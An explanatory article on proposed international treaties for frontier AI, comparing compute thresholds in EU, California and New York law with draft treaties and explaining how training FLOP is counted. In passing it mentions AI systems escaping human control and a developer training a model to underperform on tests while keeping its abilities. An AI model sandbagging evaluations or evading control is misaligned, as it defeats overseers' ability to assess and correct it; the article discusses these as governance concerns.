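# International treaties on frontier AI: compute thresholds, mandatory audits and verification

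## National rules for frontier AI and the case for an international agreement

An international treaty on frontier AI would bind states to limits or duties on the training of the most capable AI models. Under the proposals, a state would have to declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold), open it to an independent audit or, above some higher threshold, prevent it. So far governments have acted mostly on their own. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law with a compute threshold, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has opened a convention on AI for signature.

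### What frontier training takes

Frontier AI is a loose term for today's most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that produces them from data. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words. Developers then do further training, called post-training, to shape or extend what the model can do. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to a good score. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer or an action.

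The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the floating-point format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second, and legal commentators often confuse the two by writing FLOPS for both.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, close to 8,000 years. The H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would finish in a little over three months. A frontier model is too big for any single chip's memory, so the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and developers therefore pack them into large data centres with very fast links between them.

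Regulators like compute because a training run on that scale is expensive and hard to start on a whim. According to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the state's bill, the companies concerned spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital of the EU's AI Act which says that such training takes considerable planning. A developer can therefore know before the run ends that it will cross the threshold. However, compute is only an input, and a model's abilities can be greater or less than the amount of compute suggests.

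### Audit and verification

An audit is an independent examination of a developer's models, security or management against a stated standard. Auditors might test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, whether thieves could copy its parameters, or whether managers follow the company's published safety policy. The purpose is to judge whether a particular developer or model is safe enough. Verification is used to check whether a state is keeping its commitments. If a government has promised that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, other governments need a way to confirm this without relying on that government's assurances.

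A company audit can succeed where international verification fails, and vice versa. Auditors could spend a month inside a company and find its newest model well tested and well guarded, but learn nothing about a second data centre 500 kilometres away that the state never declared. Even if foreign inspectors confirm that every training run in a country stayed below the agreed amount of compute, the resulting models may still be dangerous.

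A national law can mostly do without verification, meaning proof to a foreign rival that the rules are being enforced. The national regulator can demand documents and has the backing of the courts. A treaty needs both audits and verification, and verification is harder to get.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union has the lowest threshold. The AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026 and as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and it classifies any model with such capabilities as one with systemic risk. A provider may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model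 that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies. By April 2026 tens of models were about to pass it, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold.

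A provider whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate it, including by organised attempts to find weaknesses and routes to misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. An open licence does not by itself remove these duties, according to the summary of them in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026, a set of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, did not change these dates.

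The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 29 August its AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Reports differ on which companies were asked about what. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security to developers the Commission did not name, and one about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Arab48 reports that the 30-odd companies were asked about safety and security, and that Chinese firms also received requests.

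The EU AI Act applies to developers that offer their models in the European market, whatever their nationality, so a laboratory in Beijing or San Francisco that does so has the same duties as one in Paris. The same test limits the Act's reach, since models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market fall outside it, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. On that reading, a company that trained a very large model and used it only for internal research would have no duties under the Act.

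California set its threshold ten times higher than the European Union's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the European presumption, this definition does not let developers contest a model's classification by arguing about its capabilities.

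A second test, based on revenue, determines the extent of a developer's duties. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and report their risk assessments to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents and whistleblower protections among the law's provisions. In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models outside the compute and revenue thresholds, because they come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

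New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and therefore keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost test.

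New York's amended RAISE Act also uses California's $500 million revenue test to define large developers, replacing an earlier definition based on compute. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to MultiState's summary, the amended law covers models developed or operated in New York, exempts academic research and keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but lacks the third-party audits of earlier drafts. A new state office will have power to make detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

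These laws come closest to what the treaty proposals call a monitoring threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run must be declared and is subject to oversight. None of them requires developers to get permission before training, and none sets a cap, an amount above which training is illegal.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, often described as the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It covers the effects of AI systems on people's rights and on democratic institutions.

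The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes, and give victims of violations a remedy. Article 16, the provision closest to frontier safety, requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". It also requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban. Each party decides how to meet these obligations.

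Supervision under the convention is light. Each party sets up its own national body to oversee compliance, and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they negotiate. The convention contains no compute threshold and does not provide for inspections of laboratories or data centres.

Article 3 would exclude most frontier training from the convention in any case. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, and a training run normally happens before anybody can use the model. The article also excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

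The convention's obligations are looser for private companies, which do most frontier training, than for public authorities. A party must address the risks from private actors, but it may do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. The practical worry is fair, although "exemption" is a little strong for a duty that lets each state choose its own means.

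The treaty is also not in force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, and one ratification, deposited by the EU on 15 May. Signatories must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a binding form that for now works mainly as a signal. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which reports his analysis, suggests that the delay reflects the domestic work of ratifying and caution about a Conference of the Parties that would begin to interpret the text and build shared expectations.

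### The case for a treaty and the case against

The argument for an international agreement starts from the limits of national jurisdiction. California, for example, cannot send an inspector to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The EU does reach foreign developers by controlling access to a market they want, so the common claim that national rules cannot reach them is too strong. But market access gives the EU no leverage over a developer that sells nothing in Europe, or over a military programme. And if the danger arises before release, through theft of the parameters or a loss of control inside the laboratory, a rule that applies only once the product reaches the market takes effect too late to prevent it.

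The other half of the argument is that states can undercut each other. A state that restrains its own developers may lose investment, talent and perhaps military advantage to a state that does not, while remaining exposed to the risks of foreign models. A simple two-state model illustrates when this matters. A state loses *c* by restraining its own developers, and a further *d* if the other state does not do the same. Each unrestrained state inflicts an expected harm *h* on both states.

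If *h* is larger than *c* + *d*, each state will restrain its developers whatever the other does, and a treaty is unnecessary. If *h* lies between *c* and *c* + *d*, each will do so if it can count on the other to do the same, and a treaty with good verification could provide that assurance. If *c* is larger than *h* but smaller than 2*h*, both are better off under mutual restraint than under none, but each gains by cheating, so verification is of little use without penalties. If *c* is larger than 2*h*, both are worse off under mutual restraint than under none. Much of the disagreement over treaties is about the size of *h*. People who think frontier models pose little risk see no problem for a treaty to solve, and better inspection will not change their minds.

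Coherence is another argument for an international agreement. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, weigh a framework convention on AI against a patchwork of separate measures, and count misuse and hazardous emergent capabilities among the challenges that frontier systems may create. A framework convention sets out general principles first and leaves the specifics to later instruments. The Council of Europe's convention takes this approach, and its preamble foresees supplements on particular issues. An instrument on frontier training could in theory be one of them, but it would have to get around the exclusions in Article 3, and China would still be absent.

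Those who prefer national rules with loose coordination can point to speed. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature a month later. Two years on, the Commission could fine a company under the first, and one signatory had ratified the second. National rules are also easier to correct. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, without passing the whole law again, whereas an amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. (The Commission's slowness over that figure suggests that an easy procedure is no guarantee of a prompt update.)

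Governments and companies have also coordinated without a treaty. Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York adopted its definitions within months. The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, as has the French company Mistral. The American signatories follow the code even though no American legislature has adopted it.

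New York's amendments can be cited both for and against relying on loose coordination between states. Morrison Foerster present them as alignment with California, which is what loose coordination should produce. Yet the two states aligned on the weaker standard, leaving New York with fines a tenth of their former size and no third-party audits. One case cannot establish a general pattern, and this one does not prove that New York feared losing developers. It is consistent with the concern that states which coordinate without binding one another drift towards the less demanding state's rules.

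Loose coordination looks adequate for companies that sell openly in several regulated markets, including most well-known frontier developers. It is much less useful between two rival governments that suspect each other of secretly training a large model, because neither can check and neither has promised anything. The case for a treaty is strongest between such rivals, but the practical difficulties are also greatest. As of December 2026, no treaty sets a compute threshold for AI training.

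## What the proposed agreements would require

Researchers and campaign groups have been drafting treaties based on a compute threshold since 2023. The drafts differ mainly in what they require when a training run would cross the threshold. Under the mildest, a government only has to notify its rival before the run. Others require audits or a licence for the developer, and the strictest ban the run.

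### From open letters to draft treaties

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Another open letter that autumn called for an international AI treaty with global compute thresholds. In November Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, and the researcher Akash Wasil published a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Its main provision was a global compute cap, which the parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review.

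Early drafts differed widely on the compute threshold at which regulation would begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these drafts and reported thresholds of 10^21 FLOP for Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 for a treaty by Tolga Bilge, 10^24 for a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI. All were below the 10^26 FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report to the government.

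Some drafts would let an international laboratory train larger models than companies could. Under Bilge's proposed treaty, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil proposed giving a multinational consortium the exclusive right to train models above 10^24 FLOP.

Some later proposals loosened the limits and others tightened them. *A Narrow Path*, a plan first published in 2024 and co-written by Miotti and Bilge, set far higher thresholds than either had proposed before. It would license training from 10^25 FLOP and forbid it above 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, proposed stricter limits. In an August 2025 talk, *What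 Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher outlined a ban on large-scale training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gave the full text in November and proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Declaring large runs in advance

Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, proposes the lightest requirement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. The agreement would not cap training compute, so a run above that amount would be illegal only if the developer had not declared it or had escaped monitoring.

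National law in both countries would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it could request access to the site. The parties would also agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

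In the two-state model of the previous section, the cost *c* of restraining one's own developers would be small here, because developers could still train whatever they liked. But the expected harm *h* would hardly fall, because a company could declare a run properly and then lose control of the model without its government breaking the agreement. Each side would gain warning of the other's next large model, and therefore some protection against surprise.

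Daley acknowledges that this bargain needs favourable conditions. Both governments must expect development to continue, neither may believe that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and each must stand to lose more from an emergency response to a surprise than it would gain from secrecy. A country that thought it was about to win outright would have no reason to warn its rival. Daley assumes these conditions rather than trying to prove them, because the case is meant for studying verification. The simplified model uses "a specified quantity" of computation where a treaty would give a number, and it leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

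### Audits, and a pause if they go badly

The conditional AI safety treaty of Scholefield and colleagues would stop training only under certain conditions. It builds on "if-then commitments", which are promises to act if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. At the end of that year, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit to which Scholefield and Barten belong, proposed a treaty based on this idea in *Time*. Its signatories would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

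The March 2025 version is broader. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarizes it as a proposal under which AI would be paused when AI safety institutes found that its risks, "including loss of control", had become unacceptable. The paper itself also lists other malfunctions and malicious use.

Under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, crossing a compute threshold would make an audit compulsory, and a bad result would lead to a pause. The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. The AI security institutes would set and revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could also add other measures if compute alone proved too crude.

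Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with some access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and report how much compute they used. The paper says these rules would ideally cover military models too, and that the treaty would be ineffective without the United States and China. Unlike the 2023 drafts, this treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

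The paper is a little ambiguous about who may order a pause. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development". In the detailed provisions, the institutes decide that a model's risk is unacceptable, and the state concerned must then ensure that development stops. The second reading seems more realistic, because an institute has no police force to enforce a pause.

According to the paper, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. This is a weakness, because China would then have to rely on an American government body to decide whether an American model was too dangerous to continue developing.

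What the agreements would require depends heavily on how "unacceptable" is defined. The article in Time suggests that developers could proceed if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it describes as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper sets no such limit, although a footnote cites an American goal for reactor core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 a year, which is five times as high. The difference hardly matters in practice, because current tests cannot establish a model's safety nearly that precisely.

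A conditional treaty is attractive because governments give up little by signing it. Existing models and narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, could stay in use, and a government that doubts the danger can assume the condition will never be met. The risk is that the institutes recognise the dangerous model too late, or that a government under pressure finds reasons to disagree with them.

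### Licences up to a cap

Under a licensing system, a developer has to persuade a regulator to approve a training run before it starts. If the regulator is unsure, the run does not go ahead. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay the physicist Anthony Aguirre published in 2023 and revised in 2025, both combine licences with a cap.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, A Narrow Path and Aguirre's proposal would both require a licence for training runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27 FLOP. Both proposals also limit computing speed. A Narrow Path would regulate from 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100s, and prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's speed limits are ten times higher.

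Although the training caps in A Narrow Path and Aguirre's proposal match, their speed limits would affect large runs differently. If the limits apply to the peak speed of a single cluster, and a real run gets 40% of that speed, a cluster at A Narrow Path's limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at Aguirre's limit would need nine or ten months. Unless a developer could join several clusters together, A Narrow Path's speed limit would stop large runs long before its training cap did.

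A Narrow Path proposes to begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, during which governments would build institutions and researchers would look for safe methods. It would also require developers to get an "application licence" before making any change that raises an existing model's capability, however little compute the change takes. Otherwise, a developer could train a model just under the compute threshold and improve it afterwards. But someone would have to decide what counts as an increase in capability, which is harder than counting the operations used in training.

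Aguirre instead wants to "close the gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and above all to superintelligence, while letting developers continue to build powerful tools that remain under human control. His proposed limits cover both training and inference. One method on the Keep the Future Human website is a metered licence, which would permit a fixed amount of training or inference before the user had to request more. If the increments were small enough, the authority could switch a model off by declining to renew the licence.

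### Halting frontier training

The remaining two proposals aim to stop frontier training altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments temporarily prevent training above a critical amount of compute. States would restrict the production and export of AI chips, keep a registry of them, and require hardware that counts operations and shuts down at a limit. The paper acknowledges that the most robust of this hardware does not exist yet and needs years of research.

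They also reject the conditional treaty's trigger. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can only find dangers that testers have thought of, so the amount of compute should determine when training stops. They would still use tests of general ability to adjust the threshold, lowering it when a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

The MIRI draft is the most complete of the proposals, with numbered articles, commentary and precedents from arms control. The draft presents its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise. The parties would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from developing it on their territory. Because nobody knows which model would be the last safe one, they would also ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP.

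Between 10^22 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues call the "Monitored Threshold", and 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model only with permission. Its government would first give the treaty's technical body the training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the facility, and training could not begin until both had approved it in writing, so either country could block training at a laboratory in a third country, such as France. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying.

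A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which in this draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have publicly released the parameters of many such models. A treaty cannot recall those parameters, but it can stop people from making large improvements to the models.

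The draft also requires each state to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. This limit fits the training thresholds. The authors calculate that 16 H100s, using low-precision arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but would need a very long time to break the ban.

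The limits on research go further than anything in the other proposals. States would restrict research that could improve training methods or defeat the agreement's verification. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but say that a compute cap cannot last without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A sudden advance can cut it further, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut it by a factor of seven. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that it stays below the thresholds. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

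The technical body could exempt runs from the halt, even above 10^24 FLOP, if they were for self-driving vehicles, medicine, safety testing or other uses it judged safe. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, until, for example, researchers had succeeded for years in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and had reached a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

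The conditional treaty would halt development only once the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues object that no reliable method predicts when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. Delay also means more chips in more places and more time for states to build secret facilities.

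This reply is strong for anyone who already thinks the danger is both enormous and hard to detect, but without that belief the costs look very large. The MIRI proposal itself lists several, including the loss of useful AI, the loss of the American lead, damage to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and some openings for authoritarian abuse. Any new model large enough to fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk would use at least ten times the compute allowed by the MIRI cap.

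### The thresholds side by side

The numbers in the table come from the appendix to Koopmanschap and Barten, except those in the first two rows, which come from the proposals. "Oversight" means declaration, audit, licensing or monitoring, depending on the proposal.

| Proposal | Oversight begins (training FLOP) | Cap (training FLOP) | Post-training | Oversight begins (speed) | Cap (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
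| Daley's reference case | Amount left open | None | – | – | – |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Institutes decide | None; pause depends on audit | – | – | – |
| A Narrow Path | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | – | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 (doubtful) | – | – | – |
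| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Cap of 10^23 FLOP | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | – |

The figures for the MIRI draft match its articles, but the 10^25 cap for Al Ramiah and colleagues is much less well supported. When discussing thresholds, they mention 10^25 FLOP as an example from regulatory proposals, an "initial ceiling" that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it, which is a monitoring threshold rather than a ban. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the table may reflect what the group had in mind, but it is safer to treat the number as an illustration.

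### Why the caps differ by a factor of 1,000

The caps range from 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10^27 in A Narrow Path and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where the danger begins, on which there is little evidence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the draft's numbers are conservative because the dangerous amount is fundamentally uncertain. MIRI picked a level at which it expected models to be harmless with current algorithms, and left a margin for better algorithms. The resulting cap is lower than the compute developers had already used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Aguirre wants better AI tools but objects to autonomous systems that surpass people, so he needs a cap high enough to allow those tools.

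The caps also serve different purposes. Under a licensing regime, a regulator has already examined every run above 10^25 FLOP, so the cap only has to stop runs that no regulator should approve. The MIRI draft argues that such case-by-case judgements are unreliable near the frontier because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make an advanced AI share human values. Its cap therefore has to exclude the dangerous models by itself.

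Whether a compute cap is enough also depends on how long the halt is meant to last. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve in a little over six years what takes 10^27 now, so choosing the lower cap would add about six years of delay. That could be enough for a short pause, but MIRI wants to be able to sustain the halt for decades, so it adds the limits on research.

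Duration does not fully explain the caps, however, because A Narrow Path also plans for 20 years and has the highest one. If the same trend continued, a fixed cap could not keep limiting capability for that long. To hold capability at the level that 10^27 FLOP achieves today, the cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP after 20 years, which one H100 can perform in about 12 minutes. Extending the trend that far would be rash, but the calculation shows how much a 20-year plan must depend on measures other than its cap, such as speed limits, licences for improvements to models, and regular revision of the figures. The length of the halt explains MIRI's research restrictions better than it explains the 10^24 FLOP cap.

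### What would happen to a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

A company training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 48 days. Under existing law, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk if the company offered it in Europe, because the run is five times the EU threshold. California's frontier law would not cover the model, because the run is half the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

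Under Daley's reference case, the requirements depend on the compute threshold that the United States and China choose. If they adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the company's government would declare the run in advance, the data centre would keep records for the joint secretariat, and training would go ahead however capable the model became. The company would have no obligations if they adopted California's threshold of 10^26.

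The conditional treaty also leaves the compute threshold open. If the institutes set it low enough to cover a company's training run, they would test the model at intervals during training, while auditors would check whether the model could be stolen and whether the company managed its risks properly. If the model was judged too dangerous partway through, the company's government would have to stop the run.

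*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both require a licence, and the run would use a twentieth of the permitted maximum. The company's 30,000 H100s have a peak speed of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is within the limit in *Keep the Future Human* but three times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. If the latter limit applies to a single cluster, the company could use no more than 10,000 H100s, and the run would take nearly five months.

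Under Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, a training run above 10^25 FLOP would be illegal if that figure is a cap, and subject to closer scrutiny if it is the kind of ceiling their text describes.

The MIRI draft would forbid the run, which is 50 times its cap, unless the technical body granted an exception for something like a medical model. If the company had started in secret and its government found out, the government would have to report and halt the run, and training could resume only with the technical body's approval. The company also couldn't spend the same compute on improving a model it already had, because that would count as post-training, which has a limit ten times lower.

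## How a compute threshold is set, counted and kept up to date

Every figure in these proposals depends on being able to count the operations in a training run. Normally, a developer would work out the number from the model's design, and an outsider would work it out from the chips used for the run.

### Counting the operations

To count from the model, a developer needs its number of parameters and the amount of text it will learn from, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. This gives a rule of thumb:

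training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. Before training starts, the developer knows this total and that another two trillion tokens would take the model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

An outsider who has never seen the model can count from the hardware instead:

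training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose the company trains the same model on 4,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips, the dates of the run and the utilisation could calculate the total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

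The two totals won't match exactly because chips repeat some work, for example after a crash, and the hardware count includes the repeats but the rule of thumb doesn't. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, lists this gap between theoretical and hardware FLOP among the difficulties of measuring compute. Utilisation is also easy to misstate. A developer that reports 30% and achieves 50% has used two-thirds more training compute than the inspector thinks.

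The rule of thumb is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion in the formula would give ten times as much and wrongly put the model over the EU threshold. Hooker complained that the 2024 rules did not explain how to treat such models. The sensible approach is to count the operations the chips actually perform.

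Number formats matter too, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't lower a developer's count.

The hardware formula also shows why their draft pairs a limit of 16 undeclared H100s with training thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. (The draft's shorter times, a week and two years, assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50%.)

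When Heim and Koessler reviewed compute counting in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), there was no standard method. They thought the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which would soon make any discrepancy small by comparison. That is fair for a threshold that only prompts a closer look, but two rival governments would have less room for error. If one counts 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 0.9 × 10^24 for the same run, they have to know in advance whether that is a breach of a 10^24 cap or a difference in method.

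### Why compute became the trigger

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the standard case for compute thresholds. They start from scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or they act against their developers' intentions.

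The practical advantages of a compute threshold matter at least as much for a treaty. Developers plan large runs in advance, so a government can impose conditions before training starts. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect students and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. A cloud provider can also see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without reading the customer's code or data.

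They also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without losing the underlying ability, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a worse model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published by the AI news site Transformer in the days of GPT-4, argued that although small models sometimes beat bigger ones, the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

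Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it as an initial filter. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification, testing and perhaps some precautions that regulators can later lift. The test results should determine which lasting safety measures the developer needs.

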